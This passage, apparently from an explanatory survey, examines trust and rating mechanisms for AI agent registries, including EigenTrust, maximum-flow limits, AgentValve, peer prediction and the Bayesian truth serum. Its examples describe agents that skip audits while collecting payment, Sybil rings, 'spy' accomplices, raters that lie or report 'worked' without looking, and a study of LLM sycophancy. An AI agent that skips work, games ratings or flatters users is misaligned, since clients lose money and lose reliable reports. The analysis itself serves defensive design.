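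A group of attackers can trap this walker by trusting only each other. Kamvar and colleagues therefore add a set of pre-trusted users, which are trust roots. At each step the walker returns to one of them with probability $a$. In matrix form, the scores satisfy

$$t = (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}t + a\,p,$$

where $C$ contains the local trust values and $p$ divides one unit of trust among the roots. Users who trust nobody count as trusting the roots.

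### A ring of Sybil identities

Suppose A, B and C are honest, and an attacker controls X, Y and Z. A divides its trust equally between B and C, and B divides its trust equally between A and C. C gives 0.4 of its trust to A, 0.4 to B, and 0.2 to X, which once did a good job for it. X, Y and Z each divide their trust equally between the other two. The table shows the scores without any roots, and with A as the only root and $a = 0.2$.

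| Agent | No trust root | A is the trust root |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | 0.23 |
| X | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Without a root, some of C's trust flows into the ring in every round and none comes out, so the attacker ends up with all the trust. With the root, the ring's total $R$ satisfies $R = 0.8\,(R + 0.2\,t_C)$, which gives $R \approx 0.19$. This total doesn't depend on the number of identities in the ring, so adding a thousand more would only divide the same 0.19 among more identities.

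However, the attacker can still gain from its first Sybil identity. X scores 0.04 if it works alone and trusts nobody, but 0.10 if it adds just Y and the two trust only each other. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two-identity attack against personalized PageRank, a similar method in which the walker always returns to a single starting point.

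In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, trust roots worked well against simple rings. When 40% of users uploaded only fakes and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes alone would have made 5% of downloads fake.

Attackers did better when they earned some real trust. In a network where 20 of 73 users were malicious, they did the most harm by uploading genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They were more efficient when some of them, called "spies", uploaded only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who uploaded only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, attackers got about 5,000 fake downloads this way, compared with about 2,500 when every attacker uploaded both kinds of file. On an agent registry, a spy could be an excellent auditor that recommends careless auditors.

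### Why no symmetric score is Sybil-proof

The ring takes all the trust only when all agents start out equal. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved more generally that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof.

In Traupman's summary of the result, a score is **symmetric** if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the agents doesn't change it. A score is **value Sybil-proof** if an attacker can't create an identity that scores higher than the attacker would alone. It is **rank Sybil-proof** if an attacker can't create an identity that overtakes an agent previously ahead of the attacker.

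The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose auditor P ranks first, Q second and the attacker last. The attacker creates a new identity for every agent and rater, including a P′ and a Q′, and has these identities repeat all the existing ratings among themselves. The network now has two identical halves with no ratings between them. Swapping the names of the halves leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric score must give P and P′ the same value. Unless the copying has changed the order of the originals, P′ ties for first and ranks above Q, which used to rank above the attacker.

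This argument doesn't apply to a score that is the same for everyone, but such a score is useless. Copying is also affordable. Repeating all 3,058 ratings on Ethereum would cost about 168 dollars at the median fee Xiong and colleagues measured, plus the cost of registering the agents.

The attack fails if the score depends on who is asking. Swapping the two halves would turn a client in the original half into its own copy, so the client's scores for P and P′ can differ. *MeritRank* (2022) proposes a reputation method of this kind. It calls such scores personalized and notes that they are positive only for agents that a path of trust connects to the starting point, which here is the client. No path connects the client to the copied half, so the copies score zero.

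A personal viewpoint is necessary for Sybil-proofness but not sufficient, as the two-identity attack on personalized PageRank shows. However, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reports that Cheng and Friedman also proved some asymmetric functions, including maximum flow, to be Sybil-proof.

### Maximum flow and the cut bound

Suppose each arrow now has a capacity, which is how many dollars one agent trusts another with. The **maximum flow** from a client to an auditor is the largest total that could run along all the paths between them at once without exceeding any arrow's capacity.

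For example, a client trusts R with 30 dollars and S with 5, and R and S each trust auditor X with 10. The client can send 10 through R but only 5 through S, so the maximum flow to X is 15.

A **cut** is a set of arrows whose removal would separate the client from the auditor. Everything that flows to the auditor has to cross the cut, so the flow can't exceed the cut's total capacity. If the arrows from R and S are the only ones from honest agents to X and its Sybil identities, that limit is 20, even if the attacker adds ten thousand identities that trust one another with a million dollars each. To raise the limit, the attacker has to persuade R or S to trust it more, or another honest agent to start trusting it.

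Earlier systems used maximum flow for other purposes. SumUp, which collected votes online, ignored votes that no flow could reach and limited an attacker to about one false vote per arrow from an honest user. With two such arrows, the owner of forty wallets would get about two votes. Bazaar applied maximum flow to online marketplaces run by a central operator, approving a purchase only if the flow from buyer to seller covered the price.

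A yes-or-no answer is less helpful to a client choosing among many auditors. If the client's arrows have the smallest capacities, every well-connected auditor gets the same maximum flow. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid such ties by inferring trust from payments. If a client has paid a data provider, the method looks at that provider's other customers and at whom else those customers have paid. An attacker that wants to appear among these customers has to spend money at a provider it doesn't control.

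Their looser versions of maximum flow count each fellow customer separately, so an auditor with several independent customers scores higher. They tested the methods on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. For 23.6% of buyers, the best method gave first place to the next new provider the buyer would pay, compared with 3.7% for ranking providers by their number of customers. Manipulating this method cost an attacker about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for simply counting fellow customers.

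This is a large improvement, but the test measures what buyers pay for next, which may not be good work. If clients can't tell that a careless auditor skipped the job, they will go back to it, and their payments will count as recommendations to others.

Maximum flow also scores each name separately. Stannat and colleagues point out that the method is Sybil-proof in both of Cheng and Friedman's senses, but the attacker's scores can still add up to any amount. If X opens 50 names behind the cut of 20 dollars, each name can have a maximum flow of 20 dollars, so a client that trusted each name up to its score could lose 1,000 dollars.

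### How AgentValve reserves trust

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, solve this problem by letting each dollar of trust support only one payment at a time. They build on Bazaar but replace its operator with a smart contract. Suppose a client wants to pay 10 dollars for an audit:

1. The client searches for one or more paths to the auditor that have 10 dollars of free capacity in total, or asks a service to find them.
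2. The contract checks the capacity of every arrow on these paths. It doesn't have to trust the service, because it rejects any path that lacks capacity.
3. The contract sends the money to the auditor and reserves the capacity that supports the payment. Nobody else can use this capacity for now.
4. The client reports on the work. A positive report releases the capacity and adds a direct arrow worth 10 dollars from the client to the auditor. A neutral report only releases the capacity. A negative report permanently deletes it.
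5. If the client doesn't report before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat this as a neutral report.

Suppose the client trusts R with 50 dollars and R trusts the auditor with 10. After the client pays the auditor 10 dollars through R, 40 dollars of the client's trust in R remain available and none of R's trust in the auditor does. A positive report restores both amounts and lets the client pay the auditor directly next time. A negative report leaves them at 40 and 0, so no client can reach the auditor through R.

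If the cut between the honest agents and an attacker is 20 dollars, the attacker's names together can have at most two unresolved 10-dollar jobs. The contract rejects a third until a client has reported on one of them or its deadline has passed. The auditor keeps the money even if the report is negative. AgentValve limits the clients' losses but doesn't refund them.

### How much a false complaint can destroy

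A malicious client could also abuse negative reports by routing payments through honest agents and complaining about each payment, which would delete the trust between those agents.

The client first needs an arrow into the honest network, which it can get only by paying an honest agent and posting a positive report. When it later makes a false complaint, the contract deletes the capacity of that arrow along with the rest of the path. If a path can have at most $H$ arrows, each dollar deleted from the client's own arrow deletes at most $H-1$ dollars of trust between honest agents. With a limit of six arrows, 10 dollars paid to honest agents can destroy at most 50 dollars of trust. Zhang and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, which is 40 dollars in this case.

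The attacker's real cost may be lower than 10 dollars, since it got some work for its money. An honest agent might also refund the attacker, which wouldn't remove the arrow. The attacker can also skip the complaint, let the deadline pass and reserve the same capacity again, which keeps other clients from using it. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Tests on Ethereum payments

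Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept only successful payments between different owners of registered agents, which left 12,527 of 491,079 transactions. They assumed that every payer had been satisfied. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 arrows, whose median capacity was 0.00494 ether, or about 12 dollars. They also generated denser artificial networks with up to 8,192 agents.

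The Sybil tests treated part of a network as the attacker's and added up to 10,000 identities behind a fixed cut. Two simple policies, based on the number or total value of positive reports, let clients' possible losses grow 10,000-fold. AgentValve kept them at the capacity of the cut. The results confirm that the software does what the mathematics requires, but they don't show how easily an attacker could get honest agents to enlarge the cut.

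The tests of ordinary payments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues picked 100 pairs of owners connected by a path on the Ethereum network, and tried to send a payment of at most the median capacity between each pair. The network couldn't carry the payment for 44 of the pairs. When limited to eight paths of up to ten arrows each, AgentValve admitted 50 of the 100 payments. Fewer strangers could do business than this rate suggests, because a path exists for only 1.8% of all pairs. On the largest artificial network, AgentValve admitted every payment under the same limits.

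The Ethereum network was also fragile. Removing its most important arrow disconnected 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the top five disconnected 30%.

At the assumed Ethereum prices, admitting a payment cost between 0.04 and 0.21 dollars when there was a direct arrow from client to auditor. At the same prices, one path with eight arrows would cost about 0.11 to 0.56 dollars, and eight separate paths of that length about 0.67 to 3.35 dollars. Zhang and colleagues consider the direct case common, since 87% of the payments in their data were between parties that had traded before. But a client that has already hired an auditor has the least need for other people's opinions. The longer paths matter more for a first audit, where a dollar or two is a noticeable addition to a 10-dollar price.

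### What clients have to notice

All these methods assume that honest agents know when to withdraw their trust. This is reasonable in file sharing, where a user can open a file and see whether it is the right song. The audit client sees only "no flaws found" and cannot tell from that whether the audit missed something.

Suppose a careless auditor starts with 20 dollars of trust from honest agents. It skips ten audits at 10 dollars each, and all ten satisfied clients post positive reports. These reports add 100 dollars of trust, so clients can now risk 120 dollars on it at once. No one has lied, and the auditor hasn't used any Sybil identities.

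Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits the risk at any one moment, not losses over time. If clients don't recognize a failure before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the same kind of loss can happen again. A later deadline would give clients more time but also reserve the capacity for longer. If flaws took six months to surface and the contract waited for them, an auditor with 20 dollars of trust could complete only four audits a year.

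The limit also covers only payments. If a client pays 10 dollars for an audit that misses a flaw worth 20,000 dollars to a thief, only the 10 dollars counts as risk.

Passing trust along a path also assumes that good workers rate honestly, and the spies in the file-sharing simulations did not. Even an honest agent's skill in one field may be a poor guide to its skill in another. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives agents separate reputations by topic and makes the trust they pass on depend on the content of the interaction. An agent known for its logos would then have less influence over which auditors others hire. This is sensible, but it doesn't help clients judge an audit.

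### Who chooses the trust roots

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted users essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They leave other selection methods to later research. The choice strongly affects how much trust an attacker can gain. If A and X were both pre-trusted in the earlier example, the attacker's ring would hold 59% of all trust instead of 19%.

A small set of roots is less likely to include an attacker, but it gives a few people more power. For this reason, Stannat and colleagues don't consider EigenTrust fully distributed. AgentValve also depends on its roots. Whoever sets up its contract chooses them and decides how much trust each can extend. After that, nobody needs an operator's permission to use the system, but its security proofs assume that every root is honest.

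These roots have less power than a marketplace operator because they don't settle disputes and can't stop clients from trusting an agent they have left out. They still have some authority because they decide where trust starts, and on a sparse network that may determine who gets any work.

Ramji and colleagues avoid common roots by starting from the providers that each client has already paid. They have to assume that an attacker controls none of these providers. A client that has been hiring a dishonest auditor would therefore get recommendations from a source it shouldn't trust. A new client hasn't paid any providers and would probably rely on a list someone else has published. This brings back an authority for new clients, though switching lists is easier than replacing a marketplace's operator.

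### What newcomers face

An agent that nobody trusts yet has a score of zero. EigenTrust chooses the source of a download from the zero-score group 10% of the time, so that newcomers can earn some trust. An attacker can fill this group with new names, upload fakes under each name and then discard it. If the attacker has 999 names in the group and there is one honest newcomer, the newcomer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen for each download. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new users solve a puzzle that computers can't, but this is unsuitable for a market of AI agents because it would block honest agents too.

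VouchNet, a small review service for agents, passes trust along from a few verified agents and gives unknown reviewers a weight of 0.15, compared with up to 4 for the most trusted. In its own simulation, a ring of ten accounts raised an agent's plain average by 1.15 stars but its weighted score by only 0.29. The 0.15 weight gives newcomers some influence, but it also gives forty unknown wallets a combined weight of 6, more than any single trusted reviewer has.

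AgentValve charges providers for their initial trust. A new auditor that pays a non-refundable fee of 10 dollars gets an arrow worth 10 dollars from a root, as long as the root hasn't used up its budget. A new client can make its first payment through a root, but only to a provider that the root trusts directly.

An honest auditor makes a profit of 4 dollars per audit and needs three jobs to earn back the fee, while an auditor that skips the work keeps the whole 10 dollars and needs only one job. If a cheat can skip 20 audits before anyone notices, a new name should cost about 133 dollars, as calculated earlier. But a provider that pays AgentValve 133 dollars also gets 133 dollars of trust, so a higher fee lets a cheat take on more jobs at once. Charging several dollars for each dollar of trust would be safer, although honest newcomers would then need longer to recover the fee.

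## Paying raters by comparing their reports

Trust networks limit the damage that strangers' opinions can do, but they still depend on clients that notice bad work and report it. A client has little reason to do either, because judging an audit takes effort, posting the verdict costs a fee, and only other clients benefit.

### Why raters stay silent or lie

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) distinguishes two problems. The first is that people provide too few reports, since reporting is work done for others. The second is that raters may be dishonest because they want to be nice, fear retaliation, have a stake in the outcome or worry about how their opinions will look.

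All of this applies to agents. If a client is also a registered agent, an auditor it has just criticized can give it a 0. The client may also praise an auditor that sends it customers, or complain about one that competes with it.

People left more feedback on older marketplaces than pure self-interest would predict. In a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999, more than half had feedback, although nobody was paid to leave it. But Miller and colleagues also mention the news site Slashdot, where users earned "karma" points for rating comments. The staff noticed that some ratings arrived faster than anyone could have read the comments. Some users were rating comments without reading them to collect the points, and an agent's owner could automate this.

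A payment therefore has to depend on the report's content. Nobody can check that content against ground truth, so the remaining option is to compare it with another client's report on the same auditor.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme is **output agreement**, which pays two raters if their reports match. Suppose clients who review an auditor's work conclude either "worked" or "failed". They conclude "worked" 80% of the time if the auditor is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. This auditor has a strong record, so everyone starts out 90% confident that it is good.

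Suppose one client sees a failure. Its confidence that the auditor is good drops only to 72% (0.18/0.25), because good auditors also fail sometimes. It still expects the next client to report "worked" with probability 0.66 (0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.3). If matching the next client's report pays one dollar, the client can expect 34 cents for telling the truth and 66 cents for lying. If it lies, the registry loses the most useful report, and the next client sees an even better record.

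This can happen even without a strong record. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters get a favourable impression 85% of the time if it is good and 45% if it is bad. Even a rater with an unfavourable impression thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater's will be favourable.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that output agreement rewards honesty only if, whatever a rater has seen, the same observation is also the most likely one for its peer. This strong requirement fails for any observation that is rare enough.

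### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues' 2005 solution is to treat a client's report as evidence about what a peer, another client of the same auditor, will say. A client that saw a failure may still expect the peer to say "worked", but with less confidence than a client that saw a success, and the payment rewards the right degree of confidence.

Take a new auditor that is good with probability 0.5. If a client reports "worked", the contract calculates the chance that the peer will also say "worked":

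$$P(\text{worked}\mid\text{worked}) = \frac{0.5\times0.8^2+0.5\times0.3^2}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3} = \frac{0.365}{0.55}\approx 0.664.$$

If the client reports "failed", the forecast is

$$P(\text{worked}\mid\text{failed}) = \frac{0.5\times0.2\times0.8+0.5\times0.7\times0.3}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.7} = \frac{0.185}{0.45}\approx 0.411.$$

The contract then waits for the peer's report. Let $o$ be 1 if the peer says "worked" and 0 if it says "failed", and let $f$ be the forecast. The client receives

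$$1-(o-f)^2.$$

This is a **proper scoring rule**, a payment for a forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's real belief. To see why, suppose the client really believes that the peer will say "worked" with probability $p$. Its expected payment is

$$1-p(1-f)^2-(1-p)f^2 = 1-p(1-p)-(p-f)^2.$$

The client can influence only the last term, which is smallest when $f$ equals $p$. If the peer is honest, the truthful report produces this forecast. The table shows the expected payments in dollars.

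| What the client saw | Chance that the peer says "worked" | Payment for saying "worked" | Payment for saying "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 0.664 | 0.777 | 0.713 |
| Failed | 0.411 | 0.694 | 0.758 |

An honest report pays the most in both rows, so no client gains by lying if all the others are honest. This is called a truthful equilibrium. A client that trusts the contract's arithmetic and the other clients' honesty doesn't have to calculate anything itself.

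The method also works for the auditor with the strong record, but the client has much less reason to be honest. The forecasts are 0.78 after "worked" and 0.66 after "failed", and a client that saw a failure earns 0.776 by reporting it and 0.761 by lying. A lie costs the square of the difference between the two forecasts, which is 1.4 cents here, compared with 6.4 cents for the new auditor. If everyone is 99% confident in the auditor, a lie costs about 0.02 cents. Lying about a failure costs less as an auditor's reputation improves because one report changes the forecast less.

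### What honest effort costs

Multiplying all payments by the same number strengthens the incentive without changing which report is best. Miller and colleagues use this to pay for effort.

For the new auditor, a client that looks at the work and reports honestly earns $0.768 on average. A client that says "worked" without looking earns $0.740, less than 3 cents below that. If looking takes effort the client values at one dollar, the contract has to multiply the payments by about 35 to make up for it.

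The contract could subtract a fixed amount from every payment so that, on average, a client that doesn't look earns nothing and a client that does look earns the dollar that its effort cost. However, individual payments would range from a gain of 5.13 dollars to a loss of 6.27 dollars. A contract can't collect a loss from a key that its owner has abandoned. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits in advance. If the contract never charges anyone, it pays an average of about 7.27 dollars per report under this rule.

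One dollar is also an optimistic estimate of the cost of checking an audit. If checking costs 6 dollars, as much as the careless auditor saves by skipping the work, the average payment rises to about 44 dollars. Few clients would add that to the price of a 10-dollar audit. Such payments make more sense for work that many future clients will rely on, or that raters can check in a few seconds.

The same multiplier can outweigh a rater's other interests. If a client gains 5 dollars by praising a partner, lying about a failure must cost the client at least 5 dollars, which requires a multiplier of about 78. The designer has to guess the size of such gains, and a briber can adjust the bribe to the payment.

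Miller and colleagues also consider the spherical and logarithmic scoring rules, and find that none of the three is clearly best. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report. In one of their models, its payments vary least for the same effort, but losses can grow without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the quadratic rule above is more convenient for a contract that holds a fixed deposit.

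All these rules assume that raters care about their average payment. A risk-averse rater may not, so Miller and colleagues suggest using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that bonuses with a threshold cause a similar problem. Suppose a registry gives a badge to clients that score above 0.85 on a report about the new auditor. The highest possible score is 0.887 for "worked" but 0.831 for "failed", so a client that wants the badge will say "worked" whatever it saw.

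### What everyone has to agree on

The contract needs the numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 as inputs, and the clients have to accept them. These numbers describe the raters' **common prior**, the beliefs they share before seeing the work.

Suppose the contract still uses a prior of 0.5, but a client has heard good things about the auditor and starts at 0.9. After seeing a failure, the client expects the peer to say "worked" with probability 0.66. Reporting "worked" produces a forecast of 0.664, close to the client's own estimate, while reporting "failed" produces 0.411. The client expects 0.776 for lying and 0.714 for honesty, so an outdated prior brings back the problem with output agreement.

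Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. This is risky on a registry where most past ratings lack evidence, because an owner that floods the registry with praise would also distort the payments for later reports. Miller and colleagues also suggest asking raters for any relevant private beliefs, preferably before they see the product, so that the contract can use those beliefs in the forecast.

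A harder case is the client from the earlier example whose second audit reveals a missed flaw. It knows that its peers saw only "no flaws found", so it may be 90% sure that the next client will say "worked". With the new auditor's forecasts, it earns 0.854 by agreeing with its peers and 0.671 by telling the truth. Peer prediction thus protects a client with an unlucky but ordinary experience, which the forecast allows for, but punishes one that knows from better information that the others will be wrong.

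Miller and colleagues recognize this limitation and compare it to Canice Prendergast's model of "yes-men", employees who report what they expect the boss to think. They recommend asking about several aspects separately, so that nothing else the rater knows helps predict its peers' answers. A registry could ask whether the reply was prompt and whether the client had confirmed the findings. But if few clients confirm findings, those that do still have few suitable peers.

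The method also requires that a client's own observation help predict the peer's. Suppose clients see "worked" 80% of the time whether the auditor is good or bad. Both forecasts are then 0.8, so every report earns the same. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a design for eliciting honest grades that failed for this reason. A team of AI agents proposed scoring each grader against a quantity unrelated to the grader's own observation, and the reviewing agent rejected the idea.

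An auditor can also weaken the connection between reports. Miller and colleagues designed their method for products of constant quality, and warn that sellers who vary their service over time might break the correlation between one rater's experience and the next rater's. An owner who changes an auditor's model between two jobs would have the same effect.

The basic version also assumes that raters report at the same time, but anyone can read a rating on a blockchain as soon as it appears. Miller and colleagues describe a version for sequential reports, in which the contract updates the prior after each report and scores each client's report against the next client's. The last client has no successor and so no reason to be careful, which removes the incentive for the client before it, and so on back to the first.

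To prevent this, they propose scoring the final raters in a ring, for example the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth. Nobody may see these three reports until all of them are in. On a blockchain, each client could first post a hash of its report and a random number, then reveal both after the others have posted their hashes. The larger obstacle is that most rated agents on the ERC-8004 registries have ratings from only one address, so there is no second rater's report to compare.

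### When everyone says "worked"

The truthful equilibrium depends on each client expecting the others to be honest. Suppose instead that all clients of the new auditor report "worked" without looking. The forecast is always 0.664 and the outcome is always 1, so each client earns 0.887. A client that sees a failure and reports it earns 0.653. No client gains by being honest alone, so this is an uninformative equilibrium.

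It also pays more than honesty does:

| What all clients do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Say "worked" whatever they saw | 0.887 |
| Say "failed" whatever they saw | 0.831 |
| Report honestly | 0.768 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 0.763 |

All four are equilibria. Even the last is one, because a client that expects its peers to reverse their reports does best by reversing its own.

Proving that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't establish which equilibrium clients will reach. Reporting "worked" every time is a natural choice, since that is the more common honest answer, pays the most and requires no effort. Clients can arrive at it without a secret agreement, just by noticing which reports have earned the most.

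Miller and colleagues' method can remove the extra payment by balancing the budget. Each client's payment comes from another client, and no client can influence the amount it has to pay. This is always possible with at least three clients, and the payments sum to zero whatever the clients report. If everyone says "worked", each client receives 0.887 and pays 0.887. But the clients still save the effort of looking, so they are better off than if they were all honest. Honest clients also earn nothing on average, so somebody has to add money to make their work worthwhile.

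Part of the problem comes from the fixed prior. The contract forecasts "worked" with probability 0.664 even after a thousand identical reports, and keeps paying clients for exceeding that forecast. If the raters supply the forecasts, they will predict the identical reports, which will then no longer exceed the forecast.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each rater to report what they saw and to predict what share of the other raters will give each answer. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, a rater's answer and prediction together imply the common prior, so the mechanism no longer needs it as an input.

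A rater earns more if its answer turns out to be more common than the raters predicted. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of raters that give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of all predictions for that share. A rater that answers $k$ and predicts shares $y_1, y_2, \dots$ receives

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_m \bar x_m\log\frac{y_m}{\bar x_m}.$$

The first term is the information score. The second is the prediction score, which is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prediction score.

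This favours honesty because raters treat their own experience as evidence. A client that has seen a failure thinks failures are more common than a client that hasn't seen one does. It should therefore expect "failed" reports to be more common than clients predict on average, even if it expects most clients to say "worked".

This example uses the new auditor again, with so many clients that chance plays almost no role. Honest clients predict that the share of "worked" reports will be 0.664 if they saw a success and 0.411 if they saw a failure. The table shows the information scores, calculated with natural logarithms.

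| | Share saying "worked" | Mean prediction for "worked" | Score for "worked" | Score for "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good auditor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.63 |
| Bad auditor | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.46 | 0.34 |

A client that saw a failure puts the probability that the auditor is bad at 0.78. It expects to earn 0.12 if it reports "failed" and to lose 0.29 if it reports "worked". A client that saw a success expects to earn 0.08 if it reports "worked" and to lose 0.37 if it reports "failed".

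If everyone always says "worked" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and the information score is zero. Honest clients average 0.10. The difference illustrates Prelec's theorem, restated in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), that the average information score is higher under honesty than in any other equilibrium.

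But the theorem concerns only part of the payment. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that all scores add up to zero when $\alpha$ is 1, so the average client earns nothing whether everyone is honest or everyone says "worked". With $\alpha = 0.5$, honest clients earn an average of 0.05, which can outweigh the cost of looking if the contract multiplies the payments by enough.

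The serum still requires all raters to share the same prior before they see the work, although nobody has to supply that prior to the contract. Their observations must also be independent given the auditor's quality. There must be many raters, because the observed share giving each answer is unreliable in a small group.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, gives an example of this failing with three raters. A rater that saw a good result has an expected payoff of −0.45 if it says so and 0.30 if it lies. The number of raters needed to prevent this depends on the prior, which the contract doesn't have. A rater that predicts a share of 0% or 100% can also lose an unlimited amount.

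### A version for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes keep the two questions but score each rater against only two others. Their method allows just two answers, so let $x$ be 1 for "worked" and 0 for "failed", and let $y$ be the predicted share of "worked". For client $i$, the contract picks a reference client $j$ and a peer $k$, and proceeds as follows:

1. It takes $j$'s prediction $y_j$ and finds its distance to the nearer end of the scale, $\delta=\min(y_j,\,1-y_j)$.
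2. It moves the prediction up by $\delta$ if $i$ said "worked" and down by $\delta$ if $i$ said "failed". The result is $y_i'$.
3. It pays $i$ for how well both $y_i'$ and $i$'s own prediction match the peer's report:

$$\left[1-(x_k-y_i')^2\right]+\left[1-(x_k-y_i)^2\right].$$

The second bracket rewards an honest prediction for the same reason as before. The first bracket rewards an honest answer because the reference client's prediction always lies between the two beliefs that client $i$ could hold if it also knew what the reference client had seen.

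Suppose the reference client saw a success and predicts 0.664, so $\delta$ is 0.336. Client $i$ can move this forecast up to 1 or down to 0.327. If $i$ saw a failure and knew about the other client's success, it would put the probability that the peer reports "worked" at 0.516. The lower forecast is closer to this, so "failed" pays more. If $i$ had seen a success, it would put that probability at 0.738, and the higher forecast would be closer.

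Client $i$ doesn't know what the reference client saw, but honesty is the better choice whether client $i$ saw a failure or a success. Over the reference client's possible observations, the first bracket averages 0.684 for honesty and 0.531 for lying after a failure, and 0.711 for honesty and 0.586 for lying after a success. The method relies on the quadratic rule, which always pays more for a forecast closer to the rater's belief, a property the logarithmic rule doesn't have.

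The payment lies between 0 and 2, so nobody needs a deposit to cover losses. The contract can also score clients in groups of three and publish each group's reports immediately, while Prelec's version requires withholding all reports until the end.

The restriction to two answers fits "worked" or "failed" but excludes ratings out of 100. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the method to more than two answers. The raters still need a common prior, but Witkowski and Parkes describe a related method of theirs that removes this requirement by asking for a prediction before and after the experience. A registry could ask clients for one prediction when they hire the auditor and another when they have its report.

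However, the uninformative equilibrium returns. If every client says "worked" and predicts a share of 100%, every forecast is correct and everyone receives the maximum of 2, while honest clients average only 1.47.

Witkowski and Parkes say that peer prediction can't avoid multiple equilibria without some trusted reports. They offer a variant for at least four raters that fixes the total budget, leaves out one rater at random and gives that rater whatever the others don't earn. Raters who coordinate their reports then earn no more on average than honest raters, but they still avoid the effort of rating honestly.

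The table compares the methods for the new auditor. The figures for Prelec's version cover only the information score.

| | Output agreement | Peer prediction (2005) | Bayesian truth serum | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rater submits | An answer | An answer | An answer and a prediction | An answer and a prediction |
| Prior needed as an input | No | Yes | No | No |
| Raters needed | 2 | 2, or 3 to balance the budget | Many | 3 |
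| Average if all are honest | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.47 |
| Average if all say "worked" | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 2 |

Only Prelec's version pays more for honesty than for saying "worked" every time, and it needs far more raters than most agents have. Another approach compares reports across many tasks and needs no predictions from raters.

### From theory to agents

Mytsyk and colleagues used these payments to reduce sycophancy in a language model, meaning its tendency to adopt the user's opinion. They had the model answer the same true-or-false question many times and predict its other responses. They then trained it with the truth-serum score as the reward, without showing it the correct answers. The share of answers it changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

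The robust version did not reduce sycophancy, although honesty is an equilibrium there too. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that rewarding rarer answers more highly is what reduces sycophancy, but they call this a conjecture because they tested only four mechanisms on one dataset. Their raters were also responses from a single model that they trained. Clients with different owners have different information and interests, and no one can train them all to seek the same reward.

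Bardo's *Reputation*, an undated design document for trading agents, proposes using the robust version for reviews. The agents would sell what they have learned about trading, and each buyer would give a score from 0 to 100 and predict the average score. Rewards would begin once there were five reviews. The first version of the software is to leave out these reviews and rely on performance scores that anyone can recalculate from public trading records.

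The proposal also departs from the method it cites. Witkowski and Parkes's proof covers questions with two possible answers, not scores out of 100. The document describes a reward for "surprisingly common" ratings, which is Prelec's rule. But a later passage divides the money among agents whose scores are within 0.05 of the geometric mean, which in effect pays them for agreeing.

If that passage refers to the buyers' ratings, the rule could produce odd results. Suppose four buyers give 90, and a fifth discovers that the advice is dangerous and gives 20. The geometric mean is about 67. Both 90 and 20 are too far from it, so all five buyers get nothing, including the one who gave the warning.

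## Comparing reports across many tasks

When two clients report on a single auditor, the contract needs a prior, or a prediction from each client, to determine whether a match between their reports is informative. If the clients have rated several auditors, the contract can instead measure how often their reports on different auditors match, and pay only for matches above that rate.

### Subtracting coincidental matches

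*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced this idea for people who label images, flag abusive posts or grade one another's work in large online courses. The organizers can't see the right answers or how hard anyone tried. In this literature, a task is whatever the raters judge, so an auditor on a registry can be a task.

Suppose clients A and B have both rated auditor 512, and B has also rated auditor 640. In a simple form of the rule, A receives

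$$\mathbf 1[a_{512}=b_{512}]-\mathbf 1[a_{512}=b_{640}],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the clients' reports, and each term is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't.

As before, half of all auditors are good, and clients see "worked" 80% of the time with a good auditor and 30% of the time with a bad one. Two honest clients of the same auditor both say "worked" with probability 0.365 and both say "failed" with probability 0.265, so they agree with probability 0.63. Their reports on different auditors agree with probability $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$. An honest client therefore earns $0.63-0.505=0.125$ on average.

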